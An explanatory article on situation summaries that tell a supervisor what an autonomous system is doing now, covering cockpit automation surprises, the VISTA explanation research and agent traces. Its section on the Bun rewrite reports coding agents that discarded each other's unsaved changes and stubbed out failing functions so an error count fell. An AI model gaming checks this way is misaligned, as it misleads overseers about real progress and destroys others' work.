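# Summarising what an autonomous system is doing now

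## Supervising an autonomous system and asking what it is doing now

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for minutes, hours or days at a stretch while a person supervises it. The supervisor can step in, change the instructions or switch the system off, but does not direct each move. Airline pilots supervise autopilots this way, as do operators of survey drones and search robots and, more recently, software engineers who give long tasks to programs built on language models. To step in sensibly, the supervisor has to know what the system is doing at that moment. A situation summary is a short account of what the system is doing, what it takes to be true and which goals it is pursuing. VISTA, a system from 2006, produced such summaries for simulated pilots, but the need for them had appeared earlier in real cockpits.

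### Surprises in the cockpit

In the 1980s airlines began to fly aircraft whose computers could handle most of a flight. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew one such aircraft, the Boeing 757. The pilots were mostly enthusiastic, but they had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. According to Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Wiener's cockpit observations showed that pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing now, why, how they had got into this state, and what would come next. They add that crews still ask such questions. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, give a longer list of questions from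 their own work with pilots, including some that are closer to complaints, such as "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

Woods and Sarter trace these questions to automation surprises, a term from a 1997 chapter they wrote with Charles Billings. In an automation surprise, the autoflight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something the crew was counting on. The problem starts well before the surprise, when a pilot makes a wrong entry or the automation changes mode on its own because of its internal logic and sensor readings. (A mode is a setting that fixes how the automation behaves, such as holding an altitude or descending at a given rate.) From then on, the crew misunderstands what the automation will do. The displays usually contain the evidence, but crews generally notice the mistake only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun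 descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be too little time to recover.

Woods and Sarter's evidence indicates that such surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. A situation summary is meant to improve the feedback. If it also draws on knowledge of how engineers built the system, it can fill some of the gaps in users' understanding.

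These breakdowns can happen even when no equipment has failed. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found the equipment highly reliable. Most breakdowns end harmlessly because, as Woods and Sarter stress, skilled crews notice and compensate. The exceptions can be disastrous. The clearest case is the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, although those did involve a failed sensor.

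Boeing added software called MCAS to the MAX so that it would handle like the previous 737. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The autopilot could move the stabiliser too. If the autopilot pushed the nose down by mistake, a pilot who pulled back on the control column tripped a switch that stopped the motor. But pilots naturally pull back in the very situation for which Boeing wrote MCAS, so the design disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped the motor in one case but not the other, and the pilot might have no way to tell which case it was. The system was perfectly predictable to its designer, but Barshi and colleagues argue that it looked random to the pilot, who could not answer the question "what is it doing now?"

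On the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, the crew did not know that MCAS existed. A faulty left-side sensor was giving it a wrong reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. The captain countered the software 21 times with a thumb switch, never said aloud what he was doing, and then handed the controls to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up. A one-sentence message on a screen explaining what MCAS was doing might not have saved them. A stall warning had been shaking the captain's control column since take-off, the first officer had trouble finding a checklist, and Barshi and colleagues think that stress had already narrowed both men's thinking before MCAS came on. The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. Knowing how a system works is of limited use if nothing helps the crew connect that knowledge to what is happening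 at the moment.

### Why people who only watch lose track

The surprised crew has lost situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition divides into three levels. The first is perception, where the pilot sees that the altimeter reads 9,000 feet and is falling. The second is comprehension, where the pilot understands that the automation is descending to 6,000 feet on purpose. The third is projection, where the pilot foresees that the aircraft will level off in about two minutes. Situation awareness is separate from the decision that follows it. A novice may understand exactly what is going on without knowing what to do, and a veteran's skill won't prevent the wrong action if they have misunderstood the situation.

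An instrument panel mostly supports perception. An operator who asks "What is it doing now?" wants comprehension, and one who asks "What will it do next?" wants projection, so a summary that only repeats the readings in words adds very little.

Automation makes the upper levels harder to keep because it takes away the work that used to maintain them. In MPR News' *What’s going on in the front of the plane?* (2013), an Embraer pilot describes three-hour cruises from Dallas to New York with almost nothing to do, because the aircraft now does the navigation checks, fuel calculations and maintenance notes that once occupied the crew. Wiener reports that physical work shrinks while planning and monitoring grow, and that many pilots worry about becoming complacent. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, point to a new demand, keeping track of the mode the automation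 is in.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the general problem in 1983. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) retells her argument that the more advanced a control system becomes, the more its human operator's contribution matters. An unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless when taking over. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle is a good reason to keep a summary short. The worse the trouble, the more a person has to watch, work out and communicate, so any effort an interface requires comes when the supervisor can least spare it.

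Supervisors may lose awareness because they have too little to do. FlightGlobal reports that a speaker said in 1994, "Pilots have to be able to act in order to maintain awareness," and wondered whether crews should have more work. If he was right, a summary doesn't fix the underlying problem, because it gives the supervisor a conclusion but leaves him as idle as before. His remark and the pilots' worries are some evidence, since they come from people who know the job, but only experiments on supervisors can show how much awareness a summary restores.

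### Four questions about a drone that turns back

"What is it doing now?" is easy to confuse with other requests for explanation. For example, an imaginary drone sets out to photograph twelve kilometres of power line. Its makers programmed it to fly home when its remaining charge falls to what the return trip needs plus a reserve of 15 per cent of a full battery. At 14:10, seven kilometres out, it turns round. A supervisor might ask four questions about the drone, each with its own correct answer.

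| Question | When asked | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing now? | 14:13 | It is flying home with the survey unfinished, because it takes its charge to be only just enough for the trip and the reserve. It is about five kilometres away and should land in nine minutes. |
| Why did it turn back? | Any time after 14:10 | Its charge had fallen to 41 per cent, and it needed 26 for the flight home against the wind and 15 in reserve. In still air the flight home would have cost 18, and it would have carried on. |
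| What happened on this flight? | After landing | It took off at 13:40, photographed seven kilometres of line, turned back at 14:10 when the wind had risen, and landed at 14:22 with 15 per cent of its charge. Five kilometres remain to be done. |
| How does it behave in general? | Before launch | It surveys until it reaches the charge limit, then returns. If it loses radio contact, it hovers for a minute and returns. If someone is standing on the landing spot, it waits overhead. |

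All four are true, but only the answer given at 14:13 is of much use to someone who must decide whether to clear the landing spot now. It is also the only one that is no longer true ten minutes later. It overlaps with the explanation of the decision to turn back because it includes a reason, but it gives that reason in a clause and does not weigh turning back against the alternative.

The words "takes its charge to be" also matter, because the gauge could be faulty. If the battery is really at 70 per cent, the summary still describes the drone correctly, and the supervisor can see from it which belief to check. On Lion Air 610, MCAS likewise acted as designed on a wrong reading.

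Researchers have mostly worked on the other three questions. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) call for agents that record their decisions, summarise what they did, and answer questions about specific choices. Their example is a military robot that carries out a mission and then attends a debriefing, where it reports on the whole run and a human supervisor questions it. They focus on agents that receive instructions, work with little or no interaction and explain themselves afterwards, which they expect to be far harder than justifying single choices as they arise, as a recommender system might. They also want the agent to describe itself in terms of beliefs, goals and activities, briefly at first and with more detail on request, and this requirement applies equally to an account of what the agent is doing now.

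The general question is part of what Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, call strategy summarization. A strategy summary shows how an agent acts in a selection of situations, so that a person can choose between agents or decide how much freedom to allow one before relying on it. In their medical example, an explanation of one decision gives the reasons why a system prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, while a strategy summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the system would assign to each. The hard part is selecting the situations, because a self-driving car, for example, can meet far more combinations of speed, weather and road than anyone could read through. Amir and colleagues want the selection to cover what users are likely to care about, take a reasonable time to review, and give some indication of how likely each situation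 is. Their position paper proposes this programme without testing it.

A strategy summary comes before the run and a debriefing comes after it. The supervisor at 14:13 has to make a decision during the run, with little time to read.

### The material for an answer

A situation summary needs a behaviour trace, which is a record, in order of time, of what the system perceived, which goals it held and what it did. The drone's trace contains its charge readings and wind estimates, the switch from the goal "survey the line" to the goal "return home", and the turn. Design knowledge is what people know about how the system was built: its goals, their order of priority, the conditions that trigger them and the reasons behind them. For the drone, this includes the charge rule, the priority of getting home over taking photographs, and the makers' reason for choosing 15 per cent.

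The trace and the design are each weak alone. The trace shows that the goal changed at 14:10, but not that a charge of 41 per cent caused the change, since the wind, the position and the time were changing as well. The design gives the rule but no information about what happened today. The Lion Air crew had something like a trace in the aircraft's movements and a panel full of alerts, but they lacked the piece of design knowledge that would have explained them.

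How hard this material is to extract depends on the system's internal design. It is easier with a BDI agent, a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Computer scientists borrowed this scheme from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. The beliefs are stored statements about the world, such as "charge is 41 per cent", the desires are goals, and the intentions are the plans the program has committed to. In each cycle, the program updates its beliefs from its sensors, checks which goals those beliefs trigger, adopts a plan for the most important one and carries out a step. If the drone is a BDI agent, its memory already holds the contents of a good situation summary under suitable headings, but someone still has to choose among them and put them into English.

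A language-model agent offers no such headings. It is a language model, a network trained to continue text, that pursues a task over many steps using tools. The model receives written instructions and a list of tools, then writes a call to one of them, for instance to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software executes the call and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps hundreds of times. The resulting trace is a long transcript. Goals and beliefs appear in it only as far as the instructions or the model's own words express them, and a reader has to infer the rest. Engineers also know less about the agent's design. They can read its instructions and permissions, but they have no list of the conditions under which the trained network will drop one goal for another.

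### One engineer and 64 agents

These agents have also changed how much one person supervises. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into the language Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that he used about 50 workflows over 11 days, each of them a loop in which some copies of the model Claude wrote code and others reviewed it. The 50 did not all run at once. At the peak there were four, with 16 agents each, so about 64 agents were at work together. In the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes, roughly one every five seconds. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and the account is his own.)

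For most of those days he monitored the workflows by reading their outputs himself and having Claude edit the loop when something looked wrong. He relied on checks of the code rather than trying to follow every agent. At least two agents reviewed the work of each agent that wrote code, and the test suite had about a million assertions. By Sumner's account this worked, with 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Checking the product is a serious alternative to knowing what each agent is doing, but it depends on being able to test the result and throw away what fails, which the supervisor of an aircraft cannot do.

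Even so, two of his false starts were problems with what the agents were doing at the time. About two minutes into the main translation run, agents sharing a working folder began to issue commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, which disrupted one another's work. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, that is, to convert without errors from source code into something a machine can run. The agents took this as permission to replace the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. A falling count of compiler errors would have looked like progress, but one accurate sentence about how the agents were reducing it would have revealed the problem.

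## The situation summary as VISTA built it

In 2006, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt of Soar Technology, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, published *Explaining Agent Behavior*, which describes the design of a program that writes sentences of this kind about simulated fighter pilots. They built it as an extension of VISTA, a toolkit for displaying what an artificial agent is doing. When a user stops at a moment in a simulated flight, the program produces a short text about that moment, with links to further detail. They called this text a situation summary and intended it as a starting point for the general question "What is happening now?"

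Armed forces add simulated pilots, soldiers and ships to their exercises. As these simulations grew more complicated, they became more expensive to build and use. Taylor and colleagues attributed part of the cost to outsiders being unable to see why the simulations behaved as they did. They were thinking mostly of testers and programmers, who had to check whether a simulated pilot was flying as specified. That is easier than supervising a real aircraft, because a tester can pause a recording and go back.

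### A panel for looking inside the pilot

The simulated pilot was TacAir-Soar, a program that flies fighter aircraft in military simulations. Like a BDI agent, it keeps explicit beliefs and goals in memory. The goals form a hierarchy, with carrying out the mission at the top. If an enemy aircraft approaches, the pilot may adopt the goal of intercepting it. The goals below that are to use a missile, to reach a position from which the missile can hit, and so on down to a turn of a few degrees, which is the only part that someone watching the aircraft on a map sees.

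The Situational Awareness Panel, which Taylor and four co-authors described in 2002, showed more of this on the screen. It displayed the pilot's goals, perceptions and weapons, a radar view, and the pilot's contacts, which are the friendly and enemy aircraft the pilot had noticed. It also stored the behaviour trace so people could replay a flight.

The panel was one application of VISTA, a toolkit that did not depend on how any particular agent worked. When something changes inside an agent, the agent sends a message to a separate program, which updates the display. *Categorical Data Displays Generated from Three Architectures Illustrate Their Behavior* (Tor, Haynes and colleagues, 2004) describes how a group outside the company used the toolkit to connect its own display to programs written in three systems, Soar, ACT-R and Jess. The group estimated that an expert programmer would need about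 an afternoon to connect another.

An observer outside the agent can work only with what the agent sends, and the name of an operation may be far too little. One of their programs solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, using only one operation, "move-disk", so the display showed that name over and over. For a second program, which slid numbered tiles around a board, they added a rule and a short function to send the number of the tile being moved as well. The display then showed that the program was looping on a puzzle that had no solution.

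Even a panel with plenty of information leaves most of the interpretation to the reader. It might list a goal named "get-missile-lar" next to an enemy contact. The programmer who wrote that goal will understand it at once, but a newcomer will wonder what it means and why the pilot doesn't just fire. Taylor and colleagues therefore let users ask the panel questions and gave the program information beyond the trace to answer them.

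### The questions people ask

Taylor and colleagues based their choice of questions for the program to answer on a study of the panel's users that Avraamides and Ritter published in 2002. They added some types of explanation to address questions that had come up in that study. Then they widened the list using categories that Wendy Lehnert published in 1978 and that Arthur Graesser and two colleagues later refined. Lehnert's categories cover questions on any subject. Taylor and colleagues took seven of them and gave an example of each from air combat.

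| Category | What the user wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal antecedent | What brought about the present state | "Why did you fire your missile?" |
| Goal orientation | The purpose of an action | "What is the purpose of the get-missile-lar goal?" |
| Enablement | What made an action possible | "How were you able to fire the missile?" |
| Expectational | Why something did not happen | "Why didn't you fire your missile?" |
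| Concept completion | Who, what, where or when | "Where is the enemy contact?" |
| Quantification | An amount | "How many missiles do you have?" |
| Feature specification | A property of something | "What is the range of the missile?" |

("LAR" stands for launch acceptability region, the area from which a missile can effectively reach its target.)

A program can answer a question about a place, an amount or a property by looking up a fact. Questions about purposes are harder because the trace does not contain the designers' reasons. To explain why the pilot has not fired, the program needs to know the conditions for firing and find the one that is still unmet. This is the main argument for using more than the trace. Several earlier programs that explained simulated forces relied heavily on the trace, but when Taylor and colleagues compared its contents with what users had asked, they concluded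 that it was clearly not enough.

Some of the examples are in the past tense, but the finished system accepts only present-tense questions about the selected moment. A user who wants to know why the pilot fired has to move the recording back to the launch and ask about that moment. This rule keeps the problem manageable because the program never has to search a whole flight for the events that matter. It also excludes "What will it do next?", which Wiener heard pilots ask in real cockpits. A user with a recording can play it forward to find out, which isn't possible for a supervisor watching a live system.

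A manuscript from Haynes, Cohen and Ritter's group, which Taylor and colleagues knew while it was still in progress, re-examined the users' questions from the 2002 study and sorted them by type. In *Designs for explaining intelligent agents*, Haynes, Cohen and Ritter (2009) went further with an empirical study of what people ask when they work with an intelligent system. From that study and earlier research, they derived reusable designs for ontological, mechanistic and operational explanations, which roughly cover what a thing is, how it works and how to use it. The designs are meant for people who write agents, and the examples are in Herbal, a high-level language for building them.

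VISTA's list covers those three kinds unevenly. Its seven categories cover what things are and why the pilot acts as it does, but not what the user can do about it. The list has no place for "How do I stop this machine from doing this?", the complaint that Woods and Sarter recorded from airline crews. A tester checking a recording doesn't need to ask this, but it may be a supervisor's most urgent question.

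The list of categories was an early attempt. In *A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems* (2007), McGuinness, Glass and colleagues still found relatively little work on listing and organising the questions an explanation program should handle. They proposed their own question types for systems that carry out tasks, with alternative ways of answering each.

### Where the answers come from

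In VISTA, TacAir-Soar is the pilot, and a separate explanation agent watches its trace and reconstructs what it was doing. Taylor and colleagues separated the two so that the same framework could serve many kinds of agent, and they accepted that the explanation agent would be one step removed from the pilot's actual reasoning.

The explanation agent draws on five sources of knowledge. One is the trace, which comes directly from the pilot. Another is the design rationale, or why the pilot's developers organised its knowledge and processes as they did. Domain knowledge covers aircraft, missiles and the relations between them. Display knowledge covers what the user can currently see on the screen. Explanation knowledge covers how to put together and present an explanation.

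Three of these sources are ontologies. An ontology is a structured list of the kinds of thing in some area and the relations between them, which a program can search. The domain ontology does not depend on who wrote the pilot. One entry classes the FA-18 as a fixed-wing aircraft. Others class the Sparrow missile as an air-to-air weapon and give its maximum range as 5 kilometres. The real Sparrow flies much further, so that figure is best read as an illustration. The explanation agent can therefore state the Sparrow's range from the ontology even if the pilot never sends a message about it.

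The design ontology describes this particular pilot. It includes the facts that the intercept goal has certain preconditions and serves the higher goal of executing the mission. A different simulated pilot could fly the same aircraft with the same missiles and need an entirely different design ontology. A design ontology's contents come from designing the agent, so someone has to write them down.

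The display ontology lists the things on the screen, including goals, the goal stack, the radar and contacts, and connects each of them to the object it stands for. When a user clicks on an aircraft symbol, these connections let the program get from the symbol to the contact, from the contact to its altitude, and from there to the goals for which the contact is relevant.

VISTA specifies the form of all this knowledge, but whoever builds an application must supply the content. Each new agent therefore requires a good deal of work. Taylor and colleagues did that work for only one part of TacAir-Soar, the interception of one aircraft by another.

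### From a click to a page of text

Users of the panel ask questions by clicking instead of typing. They click on something on the screen to ask about it, or on a link in a text the program has already produced. Taylor and colleagues chose this design partly because interpreting typed English was considerably difficult in 2006. It also lets the program offer only questions that make sense at the time. The program searches the ontologies for whatever is relevant to the selected moment and turns what it finds into questions. If a contact has an altitude, for example, it fills in a template and offers "What is the altitude of this contact?" The available questions change when the user moves to another moment. Users can't ask about anything the developers left out, even though that may be what a puzzled user needs to know.

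An explanation then goes through four steps, which roughly follow a 1997 reference model for programs that generate multimedia presentations.

1. The program works out what kind of explanation the user is after. If the user has moved to a new moment in the flight, the program takes this as a request for a situation summary.
2. It selects the content. For a situation summary it combines the current part of the trace with design knowledge and with its information about what is on the display.
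3. It makes a presentation plan. This is a list of things to put in front of the user, such as a page of linked text, an instruction to highlight an aircraft, or an instruction to zoom out until an object is visible. Some of these take effect immediately and others wait for a click.
4. It renders the plan as text and graphics. By this stage the plan settles the layout, so no further reasoning is necessary.

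The presentation step uses simple rules of thumb, such as putting details about an object in a linked document, and a developer can change these rules for different users. The selection step is harder, and Taylor and colleagues explain it much less. They state what a summary combines but give no rule for what it should leave out, even though the pilot may have several goals and dozens of readings at any moment.

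A situation summary describes what the pilot is doing and what it knows at a given moment, including its perceptions, its goals and the knowledge related to those goals. An object summary describes a single object and appears when the user clicks on it. For an enemy aircraft, it consists mostly of questions about the aircraft's location and properties, along with references to the goals for which the aircraft is relevant. Each question links to its answer, which appears on the same page or a new one.

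An object summary covers more when the object is a goal. It gives the preconditions that led the pilot to adopt the goal, the purpose the goal serves, what else the pilot might be doing, and why it is not doing it. Most of the reasoning about causes appears in these summaries, so a situation summary can stay short and still lead the reader to the reasons, as long as it links to the right goals.

### One moment in an intercept

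The following example uses the kinds of knowledge that VISTA used, but the flight, the entries and the wording are invented. A simulated pilot is defending an airfield, and a tester stops the recording at 6 minutes 20 seconds. The explanation agent then has the following material.

| Source | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trace, 6:02 | Contact 1 appears on radar. Beliefs: it is an enemy, and it is on course for the airfield. |
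| Trace, 6:04 | New goal: intercept contact 1. |
| Trace, 6:15 | Weapon selected: Sparrow. New goal: get-missile-lar. |
| Trace, 6:20 | Distance to contact 1: 11 km. Action: turn to heading 025. |
| Trace, 6:20 | Altitude 7,000 m, two Sparrows on board, next waypoint 31 km away. |
| Design | The intercept goal serves the mission goal. Its preconditions are an enemy contact and a course towards the defended airfield. |
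| Design | The get-missile-lar goal serves the intercept goal. Its purpose is to bring the aircraft to where the selected missile can reach the target. The pilot fires only after achieving it. |
| Domain | A Sparrow is an air-to-air missile with a range of 5 km. |
| Display | Contact 1 is visible on the radar. The launch region is not. |

From this a program could produce three sentences, with the links in italics:

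"The pilot is *intercepting* *contact 1*, which it takes to be an enemy aircraft on course for the airfield. It is turning to get into the *launch region* for its *Sparrow missile*. The contact is 11 kilometres away and the missile has a range of 5, so the pilot *is not firing yet*."

The goal in the opening sentence comes from the entry at 6:04, and the reason comes from the beliefs at 6:02. Only the design knowledge shows that those beliefs are the reason, because they match the preconditions of the intercept goal.

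The trace records the turn only as a heading of 025. The program connects this heading with the lowest active goal, get-missile-lar, and replaces the goal's name with its purpose from the design ontology. The summary's third sentence compares a distance from the trace with a range from the domain ontology, and adds the design rule that the pilot fires only once it has reached the launch region. The program doesn't use the entry with altitude, missile stock and next waypoint, which is accurate but irrelevant to what the pilot is trying to do at 6:20.

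Clicking the link "contact 1" highlights the aircraft on the radar, while "intercepting" opens an object summary of the goal, with its preconditions and the alternatives. "Sparrow missile" brings up questions about the weapon, such as how many are left. "Launch region" draws the region on the radar. The real panel had a special instruction for drawing this region, which appeared as a green halo around the target. The halo's shape depended on the selected weapon and on which way the target was facing. The final link shows which condition for firing the pilot has yet to meet.

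Removing each source in turn shows what it contributes. Without the design ontology, the program could still report that the pilot has the goals "intercept" and "get-missile-lar" and is turning to 025, which is roughly what the older panel displayed. Without the domain ontology, the program would have nothing to compare the 11 kilometres to. If the trace broke off at 6:15, the general statements about missiles and goals would still be correct, but the program could not determine how far away the enemy was or which way the pilot had turned.

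### Twelve people and three recorded flights

Taylor and colleagues tried the finished panel on people who had to judge whether a simulated pilot was behaving correctly. Testers usually do this by watching the simulation and comparing what they see with a list of requirements. This method, called face validation, is popular despite well-known weaknesses. The standard display shows a pilot's position, speed and weapons but not its perceptions, goals or decisions.

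The study had twelve participants. Six were system testers, who had never developed such agents and did not know beforehand how the pilot should behave. The other six were knowledge engineers, who had extensive experience programming agents for this kind of task. The researchers also had military experts in mind, but none was available. They randomly assigned three testers and three engineers to the new panel, the Explanation SAP. The remaining six used a stripped-down version, the Reduced SAP, that offered about as much as the standard display.

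Both versions showed the altitude, speed and heading of the pilot's aircraft and the enemy's. Both also showed the weapons on board and the planned route, and let people rewind and fast-forward. The Explanation SAP added the enemy's distance and direction, the pilot's goals, the situation summary, the object summaries, and a set of mission milestones.

All participants first studied a description of a correct intercept and answered questions about it. Then they watched three recorded flights in random order. In one, the pilot did everything right. In another, it chose the wrong missile for the target, and in the third, it began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed. The researchers used recordings so that everyone would see the same flights, because the simulation never runs exactly the same way twice. Participants answered more questions while using the panel and again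 at the end.

Nearly everybody did well, and most people in both groups answered correctly when a mistake showed in how the aircraft flew. The groups differed when the mistake was not visible in the flying, for example when the pilot took the right action, or nearly the right one, for the wrong reasons. Most users of the Explanation SAP detected such errors much more consistently. They also described the pilot's unseen reasoning better and identified particular times and distances more accurately. Testers and engineers performed about equally, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the task, the participants' similar backgrounds and the thoroughness of the written description.

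The result about wrong reasons is the most interesting one in the case for situation summaries. In the constructed intercept, a turn to heading 025 looks the same on a map whether the pilot is trying to reach the launch region or has lost track of the enemy and is going back to its patrol. A tester who can see the pilot's goal can tell which it is, and a supervisor plausibly could too. But the participants who had a situation summary also had a list of the pilot's goals beside it, and that list alone might have been enough.

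The other advantages have similar rival explanations. Seeing the enemy's distance on the screen should help people state distances, with or without a summary, and milestones could help them state times. The early intercept result is especially hard to interpret. If the rules of engagement set a distance at which the pilot may begin, anyone checking the flight needs to know the distance, and only the Explanation SAP displayed it. Some of its users may have caught the mistake by reading the distance on the screen.

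The study also had only six people in each group, and Taylor and colleagues give their results in words, without scores or statistical tests. Even large differences would have been hard to interpret with so few people. Suppose all six users of the Explanation SAP had spotted an error and only two of the other six had. If the panel made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time. The actual gaps were probably narrower on many questions, since most people did well whichever version they used.

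The study is reasonable evidence that the whole package helped people check recorded behaviour, especially where the errors were hard to see from outside. We can't tell from it how much of that was due to the situation summary. To find out, the researchers would have had to give both groups the goals, distances and milestones, and only one group the summary.

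## The behaviour trace and the meaning of "now"

The simulated pilot in Taylor and colleagues' study reported its own goals, and the testers watched recordings of it. A supervisor of a working system usually has a poorer record, and it ends at the present. The quality of a situation summary depends on what is in that record and how much of it counts as "now".

### What different systems record

Computer scientists use the word "trace" for many kinds of record. *The Secret Life of Traces*, by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, proposes a definition broad enough for most of them. A trace starts with the event that set the system going and ends with the state in which it stopped. In between are pairs, each made up of a state and a "changer", which is whatever changed that state. A program that checks whether a robot has broken a rule can work from the changers alone, but an explanation needs the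 states as well. In the paper's example, an entry for going to a restaurant explains little without a record that the agent was hungry or that the fridge was empty.

A BDI agent can supply both halves because its beliefs, goals and plans are ordinary data in its memory. In the 2019 workshop paper *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues log an event whenever such an agent takes up or modifies an intention, finds that a plan's conditions hold, chooses a plan, acts, or gains or loses a goal or belief. They store these changes instead of the agent's whole memory at each step. Koeman and two co-authors had earlier concluded that the changes are enough to reconstruct the state at any point, with much less overhead for the running program.

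Such traces are long. In a sample from Koeman and colleagues, seven entries cover a robot adopting the single goal of holding some rubble. Ancona and colleagues print the log of one reasoning cycle of a cleaning robot. Even abridged, it runs to 20 lines, and the new information in it is that the robot has moved one square and found garbage there. A summary that used the beliefs listed at the start of the cycle would place the robot one square behind, at (0,0). The perceptions a few lines later put it at (1,0), but the timestamps don't show that these are newer, because every one reads 12:05:25.

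The trace of a robot or spacecraft consists mostly of sensor readings and commands, with start and end times. The team operating NASA's Mars rover Perseverance could once nearly do without a trace, because its plans fixed when each activity would start. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a plan, with scientific observations starting at 11:54:30, a drive at 13:12:34 and pictures of the new location at 15:19:50. Anyone with that plan could work out what the rover should be doing at 13:30. In October 2023 an onboard planner began to choose the times. The team now gives it a window for each activity, such as 11:30 to 13:30, along with an expected duration and rules about order. At 13:30 the rover might be driving, still observing or asleep, and only a trace can show which. The planner is in routine use, and *Trusted AI on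 Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports over 400 plans covering more than 700 Martian days by December 2025.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent's run as a sequence of internal states, actions and observations. The transcript records the actions and observations as messages, tool calls and results, but it does not contain the internal states. The model's written reasoning has to stand in for them, although Chaduvula and colleagues warn that it can diverge from what drives the behaviour. Recent work such as *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) starts from records of this kind.

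### From events to activities

A supervisor would rather read "it is clearing the rubble" than seven log entries. To produce that summary, a program has to drop most of the entries and link the rest.

Koeman and colleagues do this by working backwards through the log. If a user asks why the robot lifted the rubble, the program finds the most recent entry in which the agent chose a plan containing that action. Then it finds the entry in which the plan's condition held, and the event that made a plan necessary. These may be far apart in the log. By default the program stops there, but the user can click on part of the answer to go further back. The program doesn't mention that the plan's earlier steps succeeded, because Koeman and colleagues think end users wouldn't count that as part of an explanation. A dictionary written for each application then translates the program's symbols into English.

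Neighbouring log entries may be unrelated, because an agent often works on several intentions in turn. A drone might aim its camera, radio its position, and then take a photograph. The program therefore gives every intention a number and follows that number through the log, so its explanation of the photograph leaves out the radio message. Koeman and colleagues had only a prototype and did no formal evaluation. They showed sample explanations to the developers of a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The developers said their users would find the explanations useful, but the users themselves have not been asked.

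*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) defines the links formally. Its trace is a time-stamped record of the agent's beliefs, the plans it adopted and the steps it executed. If the agent uses the same plan twice, the trace records each use as a separate instance, which keeps them distinct in an explanation. The central rule concerns goals. If the agent carried out action *x* at step *t*, had adopted a plan for goal *G* at step *s*, no later than *t*, and *x* is a step of that plan or of a plan it calls on, then the pursuit of *G* since *s* is a reason for *x*. Similar rules cover the beliefs that made a plan applicable, the conditions that ruled out its alternatives, and any preference between plans. If *x* does not appear in the trace at *t*, the correct answer is that the agent didn't do *x* at *t*.

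In the case study, a cleaning robot checks a grid square by square and picks up garbage at step 2. Five of the eight entries in the printed excerpt of the explanation are goals. The robot picked up the garbage to make sure it had hold of it, to take it, to carry it off, and to check the squares. The last goal appears twice, once from step 1 and once from step 2.

Winikoff and colleagues wrote the rules for questions about past actions, but this list of goals is also useful for a situation summary because it shows which activities the latest action belongs to. A summary also needs an entry for the end of each goal, because between actions nothing else can show whether the agent is still pursuing it. For a question about a past action, the start of each goal is enough, since the action itself shows that the agent was still pursuing it.

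The method also assumes that each action name occurs in only one plan instance, and programmers have to rename actions where that isn't true. Real systems often reuse actions. For example, a drone turns both during a survey and to go home, and a log that records only "turn" doesn't show which one it was doing. Koeman and colleagues avoid this problem by logging which intention produced each action. Winikoff and colleagues converted their case study's log by hand, so they haven't yet shown the whole process running automatically, though they argue that the log contains everything it would need.

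The log of a language-model agent has no intention numbers. It matches each tool call with its result but doesn't connect calls to goals. If an agent searches a program's files, opens three of them, runs a test and edits a line, the reader has to infer that these steps form one attempt to fix a bug. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each intention the model states to the action, the tool's output and the resulting change, and pointing out where the model's actions differ from what it said. This groups events by stated intention, so anything the model did without comment stays ungrouped.

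### What never reaches the trace

Some events are missing from the log because nobody wrote the code to record them. Other information is logged in a form the explainer can't use. AgentSpeaX ignores internal actions whose conditions and effects the programmers have not described. It can follow a simple inference, such as that a room is dirty because there is debris in it, but not one that involves exceptions or several possible derivations. Winikoff and colleagues argue that these gaps make an explanation less detailed but never wrong. That is plausible for a list of reasons, because a missing reason doesn't falsify the others. A situation summary is at greater risk of being wrong because it may treat a lack of log entries as evidence that nothing is happening. For example, it may report that the robot is idle when the robot is doing something the logger doesn't cover.

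More logging would not recover the designers' reasons, such as why the imaginary drone keeps 15 per cent in reserve, because the program never contained them.

Limited bandwidth reduces the trace further. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that Perseverance's planner runs its scheduler between 5 and 55 times per Martian day, about 16 on average, and goes through many versions of the schedule each time. The team had to balance seeing all this against the amount of data the rover can send, so the rover sends a snapshot of the schedule, with the conditions at the start and the end. On Earth, a diagnostic tool reruns the same scheduling code from the same starting conditions to recover the steps in between.

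This works only if the program takes the same steps whenever it starts from the same point. A language-model agent usually doesn't, because the model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a website or database may return something different the second time. If the agent's log omits a step, a rerun may produce a different one.

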